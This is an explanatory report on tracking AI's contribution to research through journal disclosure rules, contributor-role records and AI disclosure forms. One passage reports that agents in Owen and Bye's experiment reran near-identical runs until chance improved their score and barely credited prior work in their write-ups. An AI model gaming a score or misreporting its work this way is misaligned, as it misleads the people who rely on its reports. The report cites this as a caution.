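# Tracking how much AI systems contribute to research as a signal of R&amp;D automation

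## Research automation and the records that might show it

Research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of scientific research. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in many fields, and nearly half reported using some form of AI every day. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems in the research and development that produces AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, apply the term to anything from an AI system that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that run the whole process.

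Definitions of AI R&D automation differ on whether AI must speed up the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. By this definition, a tool that researchers use all day but that saves them no time is not automation. Chan and colleagues ask only whether AI carries out part of the work. Their definition is easier to measure with because the effect on speed can be assessed separately.

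### Why forecasters care

Speeding up AI research differs from speeding up chemistry because it produces better AI systems, which may in turn be better at AI research. The early computer scientist I. J. Good described the extreme version of this feedback in 1964 and called it an "intelligence explosion". In the mechanism Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable systems, and many copies of those systems can then search for further improvements around the clock, for as long as there is computing power to run them. In some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate would then take months, according to the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

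Whether the loop behaves like that depends on what slows it down. Possible limits include computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. At the July 2025 workshop, some participants expected each round of automation to speed up the next. Others expected progress to stall at tasks AI cannot do, or expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that only they could do. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement, because each side can fit contrary evidence into its own view. Someone who expects an explosion can treat a bottleneck as a tooling problem that will soon be solved, while someone who expects a plateau can treat rapid automation as a sign that the easy tasks are running out. The participants still wanted better indicators.

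METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent attempt to measure the loop from outside a company. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic to be improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included in the comparison.

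Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain, within a year. Cotra also explains that a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy depends on whether capabilities are advancing twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and whether AI is plausibly the reason. Yet Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate of the acceleration is therefore important but hard for outsiders to check, which is a good reason to look for evidence that is already public.

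### The stages of an AI research project

A research project starts with someone deciding which technique, behaviour or explanation is worth the time and computing power. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

Next comes the design of an experiment: what to compare with what, on which data, and what result would count against the idea. Somebody then writes the code. In mid-2025, according to Toner and colleagues, engineering tasks of this sort, and coding above all, were where AI systems appeared to help most. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run occupies many machines for a long time, and somebody has to watch it for signs of failure. Chan and colleagues found little data in early 2026 on how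 well AI does this. By November, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, could report the success rate in the title for agents at OpenAI. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs, over many steps.)

The next stage is analysis, where AI systems already draw charts and pick out patterns across runs. The write-up comes after that. People outside AI companies also commonly use AI for writing. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use.

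At any of these stages, AI can do anywhere from a little to nearly all of the work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, rates AI's role in research tasks from 0 to 5. At level 2 AI *assists*, speeding up or improving parts of the task while a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At level 3 it *collaborates*, doing large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4 it *leads*, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5 it is *autonomous*, with little or no human involvement. In the coding stage, an AI system that suggests the next function assists. One that is told to "implement this training method" and returns a working program for review leads. A system completes the stage autonomously if it writes the program, tests it and moves on to the experiment without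 anyone stepping in.

An AI system that can complete several stages of a research project may still fail at the whole project. Two experiments from 2026 had very different results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one of them, in which agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best achievable performance. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

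In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two agents 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the agents' models had never seen. The best result, after an adjustment for slower training, reached 15% of the human paper's gains. Both agents also repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on, so records of AI contributions to research shouldn't rely on an agent's own account without checking it. The models in this second experiment were more recent than those in the first, so the contrast in results probably has more to do with the problems than with the models' general ability.

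### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"How much AI contributed" to a research project can mean four things: whether anyone used AI, what share of the work it did, how much the project still needed people, and how much faster the research went. The answers can differ widely for a single project, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model learns arithmetic better when the easy problems come first. The table gives the time for each stage, with and without an AI system.

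| Stage | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI | What the AI system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Designing the experiment | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Writing the code | 3 | 0.5 | Writes 90% of the lines |
| Running the experiment | 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| Analysing the results | 1 | 0.5 | Draws the charts, drafts the analysis |
| Writing up | 1 | 0.5 | Drafts and edits the text |
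| Total | 10 | 6.5 | |

The simplest quantity is *use*, meaning whether the researcher used AI at all. In this case they did, but they would also count as having used it if they had only asked a chatbot to fix the spelling.

The *share of the work* done by AI depends on what one counts. AI wrote 90% of the code, took part in three of the six stages, and replaced half of the researcher's labour, since the experiment runs unattended and the remaining stages shrink from seven weeks to three and a half. All three figures are correct, but a reader needs the denominator to know which one is being reported.

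Suppose that during the analysis the researcher notices that some test problems had slipped into the training data, so the gain shown in the AI system's chart isn't real. Spotting this takes an afternoon, a negligible share of the hours worked, but without it the paper would be wrong. The project's *need for people* therefore stays high even where AI does a large share of the labour.

The project took 6.5 weeks instead of 10, so its *speed* was about 1.5 times as high. If the computing cluster had been busy and the experiment had taken 13 weeks, the project would have taken 16.5 weeks instead of 20, making it only 1.2 times as fast. The use of AI, its share of the work and the need for the researcher would have been the same.

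The researcher's labour halved, so someone who fills the waiting time with other projects might produce twice as much. Researcher uplift is this ratio of the research output a person produces with AI to what they would produce without it. R&D speed-up is how many times faster overall research progress is because of AI, after accounting for limits such as computing power. The two can differ greatly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers' labour would have to go about five times faster for the pace of AI progress to double.

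Several figures could be quoted as "the" effect of AI at Anthropic. They differ without contradicting one another because they measure different things. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with AI as without, and Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's later figure for the pace of model improvement was a factor of about two.

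OpenAI's numbers can be misread in the same way. Its research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, but Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, not how many discoveries they make. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which is evidence about how much the work still needs people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress will probably not keep pace with the company's measures of agent use and coding, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Scientists elsewhere already face such bottlenecks. Codreanu and colleagues' respondents said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, but also that their backlog of untested hypotheses has grown.

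### What benchmarks leave out

Most public evidence about AI's research ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone with access to a model can repeat its benchmark tests. Benchmarks also give early warning, because an AI system must be able to do a task before anyone can rely on it for that task.

Benchmarks measure what AI could do under test conditions, and Chan and colleagues list how these differ from the conditions of real research. Most current benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out the choice of ideas. Their goals are clear, whereas research goals are often vague and shift along the way. They usually test an AI system working alone, though in practice people and AI systems share the work. A high score also does not show whether a research group has adopted the system, or what the group lets it do unsupervised. Epoch AI similarly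 complains that forecasters draw trend lines through whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of tasks that AI can finish, and then guess where on the line automated research begins.

Filling the gap requires evidence of what happens in practice, some of which can come from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three, including how much of AI R&D is done by AI. But companies decide what to release, and Toner and colleagues describe the available information as patchy and voluntary.

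One indicator that Toner and colleagues suggest is the fraction of improvements "for which AI would deserve first authorship". The idea is borrowed from scientific publishing, which has long kept three main kinds of records of who did what.

A paper's author list assigns credit and responsibility for the work. In many fields, the order of names roughly indicates who contributed most.

Contributorship also records what each person did. A paper might credit one author with the software and another with the analysis, often using a standard list of roles called CRediT.

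Disclosure here means the AI-use statement, a passage or form field in which authors say whether and how they used AI. It is the newest of the three and the only one directly about the AI system.

Such records appeal to forecasters because they concern real projects and the people who write them know what happened. They are also public and accompany papers in every field, year after year, so in principle one could count them and plot a trend. But publishers designed them to settle credit and accountability, not for measurement. They also exist only for published work, which leaves out much of what AI companies do.

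### From the work to the inference

A forecaster's conclusion about research automation is several steps removed from the work an AI system did on a project. A journal or conference sets a rule about what authors must report, and the authors decide whether to report the AI system's work in a recorded statement. Somebody then combines many statements into an aggregate number, such as the disclosure rate, which is the share of papers in a set that carry a statement reporting AI use. The forecaster draws an inference from that number.

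Information can be lost at every step. In the arithmetic project, a journal might exempt help with wording and ask only about AI in the research itself. The researcher might omit the coding agent as an ordinary tool, or might write "we used an AI system for coding and editing", which is true but leaves out the 90%, the afternoon that rescued the result and the three and a half weeks saved. Whoever compiles the statistics then records this as a single "yes".

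The losses also distort trends. Imagine 1,000 papers, of which 600 involved AI. The rules require a statement for 400 of those, and 100 of the 400 include one. The disclosure rate is 10%, while the true rate of use is 60%. If 200 papers include a statement the next year and nothing else changes, the disclosure rate doubles, and a forecaster who reads it as a measure of use will wrongly infer a surge in automation. If the rules covered every use and everyone complied, the disclosure rate would be 60%. Even then, it would count papers with any AI use, so the arithmetic paper would add one to the total whether its experiment had run for three weeks or thirteen.

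## What journals and conferences require authors to disclose

Scientific publishers began writing rules about AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers in all fields, set the pattern in 2023. Both ruled that an AI system cannot be an author and that researchers must declare their use of one (He and Bu, 2025, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*). As of late 2026, almost all publishers agree on authorship, but they disagree about which uses of AI authors must report.

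### Why an AI system cannot be an author

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires each author to contribute substantially to the work's design or data, help draft the text or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the accuracy and integrity of the whole work.

An AI system could plausibly do enough work to meet the first two conditions, but it cannot meet the fourth. ICMJE excludes chatbots because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Part of COPE's reasoning, which appears in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), is that an AI system is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright.

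The bar on AI authorship is based on accountability, so it applies however much of the work AI does. The author list of the arithmetic project would be the same whether AI wrote 90% of the code or none of it. Computational Complexity describes a hypothetical case in which a researcher works on a paper with a student by email, then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and returning the answers. The student should be removed from the author list, but the paper then has a single author even though ChatGPT did part of the work. Someone counting authors would see a smaller team and no sign that AI was involved.

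The bar also applies only where a publisher enforces it. OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous geometry question that one of the company's models settled in May 2026, lists OpenAI as its only author. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, could not have printed that byline in its journals, because its rules required every author to be an identifiable human and did not permit collective authorship (ACM, 2023). But AI companies can publish on their own websites, where no journal's rules apply.

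### Which uses authors must report

In 2023 ACM told authors to disclose all content they had created with generative AI, including text, code, data and citations. Spelling and grammar correction and translation were exempt, and authors who were unsure had to err on the side of disclosure. By June 2026 ACM no longer required authors to disclose AI used for writing. SIGCSE TS, an ACM conference, reproduces the new wording in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. The wording covers only AI used "to conduct research", which includes designing experiments, coding, running simulations, analysing data and anything else directly relevant to the conclusions.

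This rule is better for forecasters because it removes the statements about grammar and keeps the ones about research. But it also breaks the time series. The number of ACM papers with a statement could fall in 2026 and 2027 simply because authors no longer have to disclose using AI for writing. The break will spread beyond ACM if other organisers keep following its policy. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reports that 21 of 65 leading computer science conferences link to, mention or quote ACM's policy.

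In its current *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, Springer Nature, one of the largest journal publishers, tells authors to declare AI use even for copy editing. Its earlier policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted "AI assisted copy editing", and Enago's *Springer AI Guidelines* (2026), a summary for authors, still listed that exemption on 30 March 2026.

The new policy in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) also sorts AI uses by risk. Green uses include polishing language, but also cleaning data and comparing possible methods. Amber uses, such as suggesting an experimental approach or finding patterns in data, are permitted with human oversight and disclosure. Red uses are forbidden. The policy is unclear about whether green uses must be disclosed. The risk table recommends disclosure for the sake of trust but doesn't require it, while the guidance page calls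 for a declaration of any use. An author who had an AI system clean a dataset could reasonably decide to disclose it or not.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, bases its disclosure rules for AI use mostly on how new the output is. In *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*, Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024) exempt proofreading and predictive typing but tell authors to identify AI-generated passages, even if the ideas in them are old. Authors should also disclose a new idea from a model if it would have earned a human colleague co-authorship or an acknowledgement. This rule comes closer than most to what forecasters want to know, because it concerns AI's intellectual contribution. But the policy's list of uses has no entry for coding, running experiments or analysis, so those fall under a general duty to disclose generated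 content.

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, has the narrowest rule. Authors in its main track need to describe an agent or a large language model (LLM) only if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method. They don't need to mention using one for editing or "basic code assistance". What counts as non-standard changes over time. Once every laboratory uses coding agents, using one will be standard, so the number of NeurIPS papers that report AI use could fall because automation has spread.

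ICMJE's rule is among the broadest. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the committee asks users to name the tool and its purpose. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose may count as misconduct in some circumstances. The table compares these five rules.

| | Trigger | Exemptions | Detail | Place | Penalty |
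|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any use in producing the work | None stated | Tool and purpose | Cover letter, and methods or acknowledgements | Correction, or in some cases a finding of misconduct |
| ACM | Use in the research itself | All help with writing | Specific uses, in detail | Methods | Rejection or retraction if AI use damages the content |
| ACL | Generated content and new ideas | Proofreading, predictive typing | Which passages AI generated | Acknowledgements | Public correction or, rarely, retraction |
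| NeurIPS main track | Important, original or non-standard part of the method | Editing, basic code assistance | No set list | Experimental set-up | None specific to disclosure |
| Springer Nature | Any use, though unclear for green uses | None stated since the 2026 change | Tool versions, dates, prompts and extent of AI's contribution | Methods, and a declaration at the end | Existing research-integrity procedures |

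The arithmetic project would require a different disclosure under each policy. Its AI system wrote most of the code, drew the charts, and drafted part of the analysis and the text. Under ICMJE's rule, the researcher would report the analysis and charts in the methods and the writing in the acknowledgements. ACM would ask the researcher to disclose the code and the analysis but not the writing. ACL would ask for disclosure of the generated text and probably the code. At NeurIPS, the researcher could argue that the method is to put easy problems first, so the coding agent isn't part of it and there is nothing to report.

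Two other computing societies, AAAI and IEEE, ask authors to disclose any use of AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi judged both policies open-ended, with little guidance on when or where to disclose, and found that none of AAAI, IEEE, ACM and ACL gave specific guidance on which details to include. That seems slightly harsh on IEEE, which tells authors to disclose AI use in the acknowledgements and to identify the system, the affected sections and how they used it. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, told its 2026 authors to disclose any use of an LLM and threatened to reject papers that concealed extensive use.

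Among the journals, *Science* asks for the most reproducible detail. Its authors must declare AI use in the cover letter and give the full prompts in the methods section. Elsevier requires a separate declaration but exempts spell-checkers, grammar tools and reference managers, according to *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship (2025–2026)*.

Oxford University Press announced new guidelines on disclosing AI use on 10 September 2026, after a survey in which nearly three-quarters of researchers were unclear about what to disclose. The guidelines cover books and journal articles and expect authors to be transparent about any "significant" use (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). That threshold suits a rule about responsibility, since readers don't need to know about every spelling correction, but it works less well for measurement because two authors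 who used the same tool in the same way can disagree about whether the use was significant.

Some publishers also forbid certain uses. The medical journal *JAMA* updated its rules in August 2026, and RheumNow (2026) reports that authors should no longer use AI to write opinion pieces or generate references. Springer Nature's red category includes delegating an author's responsibility to AI and presenting AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions as human work. A researcher who let an agent do most of a study's reasoning would have to disclose something close to a forbidden use. Disclosure statements may therefore be least informative about projects near the top of Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale, which matter most to forecasts of research automation.

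### What happens to authors who break the rules

Journals and conferences tend to penalize authors for bad content, whether or not they disclosed that AI produced it. ACM reserves the right to reject a paper, or retract it after publication, if AI use has compromised its integrity. SIGCSE TS also treats references to nonexistent papers as grounds for rejection without review.

Many researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv before peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, though authors may still use AI. According to FlowingData (2026), Dietterich based the ban on the existing code of conduct, which makes every named author fully responsible for a paper's contents.

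ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include invented references and leftover chatbot text, such as a note telling the author to insert the actual measurements. After the year is over, an author can request reinstatement, but in a number of cases arXiv will first ask for peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. ArXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, though it would leave a collaboration of thousands to identify and discipline the member at fault.

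A count of these suspensions would measure carelessness and how well arXiv detects it. An author who checks the output but doesn't disclose that AI produced it runs little risk. If models invent fewer references, suspensions could fall while AI use rises. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

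ArXiv's computer science section now considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, according to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a commentary by an ACM conference organiser. These are the kinds of paper that AI can most easily mass-produce, so disclosure rates for arXiv papers from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

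### What a statistician could count

The biggest gap in these records is the lack of explicit reports that no AI was used. If a paper has no statement, the authors may have used no AI, used it only in ways the rule exempts, or failed to disclose use that the rule covers. A statistician can count the papers that report AI use but cannot tell how many of the rest fall into each of these groups.

ICMJE recommends that journals ask every author at submission whether they used AI, which could fill the gap. But authors have to describe their use in the paper only if they answer yes, and journals do not normally publish cover letters with the article. Among journals that require disclosure, He and Bu found that most ask for it in places such as the methods or acknowledgements, and only a few ask through the submission system or a cover letter. The organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track,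 by contrast, required a statement at submission of how authors had used AI, "if at all". They also limited AI use to copy-editing and similar changes to the text, so the statements cover an unusual set of papers.

*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that Springer confirmed to one journal's editorial board, on which De Bie serves, that AI statements will become obligatory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. This is one editor's account, and Springer Nature's August 2026 policy asks authors to declare AI use but does not require a statement from those who used none. If Springer does extend the requirement to everyone, its journals will be among the first large sources from which one could calculate rates of both declared use and declared non-use.

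Even then, the meaning of a "yes" would depend on the rule:

- At AAAI, IEEE, ICLR and journals that follow ICMJE, a statistician could count papers that report any use. Separating a corrected paragraph from an automated experiment would mean reading each statement.
- ACM's new rule allows a count of papers that report AI in the research itself, and its methods sections could show at which stage. It no longer yields anything about writing.
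- NeurIPS statements reveal how often AI is a notable part of a method. They cannot show how often researchers used coding agents along the way.
- ACL's could show how often authors credit a model with a new idea, which few other rules single out. The count depends on authors recognising that the idea came from the model and judging that it deserved credit.
- Prompts in *Science* papers would let a reader classify the tasks that authors gave to AI, though not how much of the result survived into the paper.
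- Elsevier's separate declarations are easy to locate, but leave out the exempt tools.
- At Oxford, the count would be of uses that authors considered significant.

Another problem with broad rules is that authors may not know they used AI. *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* gives the examples of a code editor that completes a line with a model and a spreadsheet that fills in missing values, and argues that disclosing such uses will soon be as uninformative as disclosing that one used software. This argument is persuasive for a code editor's suggestions but weaker for an agent that designs and runs an experiment, because someone tracking automation needs to tell those two uses apart.

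Hardly any of the rules cover how much of the work AI did. Springer Nature comes closest by asking for "the extent of AI contribution", but it sets no unit, so one author might give a percentage of the code and another might write "substantial". The rules also don't require an estimate of the time saved. Researchers could therefore use the statements to track which tasks authors report using AI for, but not to calculate AI's share of the work or how much it sped the work up.

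Finally, the statements are hard to collect. Most are free text, and the section they appear in depends on the publisher. He and Bu took basic publication data for 5.2 million papers largely from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, but they had to search the papers themselves for disclosures. Copyright and technical limits reduced that search to 164,579 papers, and those from publishers with many free-to-read articles were easier to obtain. A search of only the methods and acknowledgements would also miss a declaration placed in its own section before the references.

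Disclosure statements would be easier to combine if they used a common vocabulary. The STM Association, a trade body, offers publishers a shared list of uses in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), but leaves each publisher to decide which uses authors must declare. Publishers could also count the statements, since they hold the submission records and the full text. The European Association of Science Editors urged journals to do something similar in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), which asks them to monitor whether authors follow their AI policies and regularly publish the results.

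## Contributor roles and other structured records of AI's part in a project

Free-text statements are hard to count, and a form with fixed fields would be easier. Journals already have one for people, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which lists 14 kinds of work that authors use to record who did what on a paper. It came out of a workshop that the Wellcome Trust and Harvard University hosted in 2012, and it became a US National Information Standards Organization (NISO) standard in 2022. CRediT has no place for an AI system, so several researchers have designed separate forms for AI. One conference tried such a form on its submissions in 2025.

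### What CRediT records

Ten of the roles roughly follow a project from start to finish: conceptualization, methodology, software, data curation, investigation (which includes performing the experiments), validation, formal analysis, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing it. The other four are supervision, project administration, resources, and funding acquisition. One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one. Authors leave out any role that doesn't apply, according to NISO's *For researchers*.

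When people share a role, a journal can ask whether each person's part was "lead", "equal" or "supporting". These degrees are optional, and NISO notes that they are not currently part of the standard. They are also relative, so the lead on software may have written half the code or nearly all of it.

Each role has its own web address. Under the tagging rules in JATS4R's *CRediT taxonomy*, publishers should attach that address to a contributor's name in the article's underlying file. A computer can then recognise the investigation role even if the printed label is "data collection".

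For most of CRediT's history, contributor roles were recorded only in the articles themselves. In July 2026 Crossref, the registry where publishers deposit basic data about their papers, added CRediT to its format (Clark, 2026, *Schema 5.5 now available*). In November, OpenAlex made roles searchable for about 3 million works. *OpenAlex now shows who did what on a paper* (Jason, 2026) puts the coverage at about 7% of all articles published since 2022, and at 11.8% of the 2024 articles whose full text OpenAlex holds.

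*Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure from a different database, where 22.5% of 2024 papers with available text used CRediT. Part of the gap probably arises because OpenAlex records a printed statement only if it uses CRediT's exact terms and every role belongs to someone on the byline. Uptake is highest in engineering, biomedicine, biology and chemistry, so CRediT is a better source on research automation in those fields than on AI R&D automation.

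All of this describes people. The tagging rules apply roles to "an individual contributor", and the committee's list of example tasks mentions AI only as something a person applies to data. If an agent writes a paper's code, the researcher who directed it takes the software role, just as if they had written it themselves. *Rethinking Publication* (2026) points out that CRediT can credit a researcher with conceptualization but offers no way to judge whether an AI pipeline could have produced the same idea.

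A rise in the number of roles per author would be weak, indirect evidence of automation without some direct record of AI use. The number might rise if AI lets one person do the work of three, and this is easy to check in OpenAlex's data. But it could also rise because teams shrink when funding falls, or because authors may start to claim roles more freely.

### Whether NISO will update it

Liz Allen and Veronique Kiermer, who co-chair the NISO committee responsible for CRediT, marked the system's tenth anniversary in December 2025 with a comment in *Nature*, *A ten-year drive to credit authors for their work*, written with two colleagues. Journals still use version 1.0, from 2015. In the paper by Hosseini and colleagues on what an update would involve, Allen, Kiermer and other committee members acknowledge that the roles need updating, partly because of AI's growing part in research.

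The same paper gives three reasons for caution. Researchers in different fields want different changes, so no single list is likely to satisfy them all. Adding many roles, or revising the list often, would make CRediT harder to use across disciplines. A revision would also take coordination and money that the committee doesn't currently have.

NISO's *Working Group Connection, April 2026* (2026) describes the committee's work as outreach, example tasks and possibly tracking adoption or mapping CRediT to related taxonomies. The list includes neither a revision of CRediT nor a role for AI. Forecasters should probably assume that CRediT will continue to describe only people for at least the next few years.

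### Forms designed for AI

The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework is the closest imitation of CRediT. Weaver, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework*, a 2024 article, proposed a statement at the end of a paper that starts with the AI tools, their versions and the dates of use. Authors then add whichever of 13 other headings apply, with a short description under each:

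- conceptualization, methodology, information collection and data collection method (which includes developing software for the study)
- execution, data curation, data analysis, interpretation and visualization
- privacy and security, review and editing, translation, and project administration.

Fixed punctuation separates the headings so that a computer can split the statement into parts. Someone tracking AI use could therefore count how many papers report AI in data analysis without interpreting any prose. No heading covers how independently the AI system worked, though an author could mention it in a description.

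Two design choices limit what the counts would mean. Weaver adjusted the roles borrowed from CRediT because an AI system cannot be an author, and AID has no heading for writing the original draft. An author whose AI system drafted whole sections must therefore report this under review and editing, the same heading used by an author who had a few sentences polished. Authors who used no AI leave the statement out, so a missing statement could mean either no AI use or undisclosed use, as it could under most journal rules. Weaver has since recommended AID as the basis for an international standard.

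GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, is organized around the tasks a person hands over to AI. Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025), in *GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)*, designed it because existing frameworks such as CRediT left a gap in covering AI. Price (2025), in *GAIDeT*, reproduces its creators' summary of the fields: what the researcher delegated, at which stage, how they used the output, and which version of the AI system was involved. Future Campus' *Research integrity demands an AI taxonomy* also lists who remained responsible. Like CRediT's roles, GAIDeT's have machine-readable identifiers.

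Authors create a GAIDeT declaration with an online generator. They enter who is making the declaration, name the tools and tick tasks on a list, as Times Higher Education's *Why universities must lead honest AI disclosure* explains. The generator then writes a paragraph stating that the authors delegated tasks such as code generation and data analysis "under full human supervision". That phrase is part of the standard text, so a researcher who checked every line and one who glanced at the final chart would produce the same declaration. This makes GAIDeT nearly useless for tracking autonomy.

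A proposal presented at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, does grade autonomy. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, objects that most policies treat a grammar check and an autonomous hypothesis generator alike, and sorts AI contributions into four levels:

1. A *tool* carries out computations that people specify, as when a biologist predicts a protein's structure with AlphaFold. Authors cite it or mention it in the methods.
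2. An *assistant* suggests or filters options and a person decides. Authors acknowledge it and give details of the model.
3. A *collaborator* generates hypotheses and designs experiments, which people validate.
4. An *autonomous discoverer* does research from end to end, and the core findings come from it.

At levels 3 and 4, the paper would need a section on the AI contributor with four fields: the system's identity, its role, how people validated its work, and its known limitations. Named people would also take responsibility for specific parts of the paper.

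This scale assumes that autonomy and intellectual contribution rise together, but they often don't. In the arithmetic project, the AI system might have written 90% of the code with hardly any supervision, yet it had no part in the hypothesis or the design. It would therefore count as an assistant at most, and the mandatory section wouldn't apply. A great deal of automated engineering would go unrecorded for the same reason. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) avoids the problem by recording control separately from what the AI system generated, although it covers only text, not whole research projects.

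In the newest proposal, *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December), Trattner (2026) argues that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, even though AI systems now help people decide what to study. Researchers would keep a short record during the work so that others could check those choices. This would be a closer measure of autonomy than a list of tasks, because it covers AI's influence on the direction of a project. Records made at the time should also be more accurate than a form filled in from memory months later. However, they would be harder to add up, since a project can involve hundreds of choices and researchers will disagree about which are worth recording.

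### Agents4Science, a conference for AI first authors

The most informative trial of a structured form took place at Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues from Stanford University and Together AI organised the conference and describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). They required an AI system to be the first author and to have contributed substantially to planning, execution and writing, but allowed people to be co-authors.

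Every submission came with a checklist that divided the research into four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiment, analysing and interpreting the data, and writing the manuscript. For each stage the authors chose one of four categories:

- **A:** people did at least 95% of the work
- **B:** people did 50–95%
- **C:** AI did 50–95%
- **D:** AI did at least 95%

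The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI models reviewed the remaining 253, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. Authors chose D for all four stages in 23.3% of submissions, the most common pattern, and C or D throughout in 56.7%. People tended to be more involved in the hypothesis and design, and AI did more of the analysis and writing.

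Among accepted papers, the share with D throughout fell to 14.9%. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve people more, but the evidence is thin. About seven of the 48 accepted papers were D throughout, compared with about 11 expected at the rate seen among submissions, and that difference could easily be chance. The share with C or D throughout hardly changed, at 55.3%. Acceptance was also an imperfect measure of quality because AI models did the first round of reviewing. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed from the human experts by an average of 2.73 points on a six-point scale.

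Even the number of fully automated papers is open to dispute. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes an AI research system with an accepted paper at the conference, counts only five accepted papers as fully AI-generated. The discrepancy may come from the definition, since category D allows people to do up to 5% of the work, which could include choosing the question.

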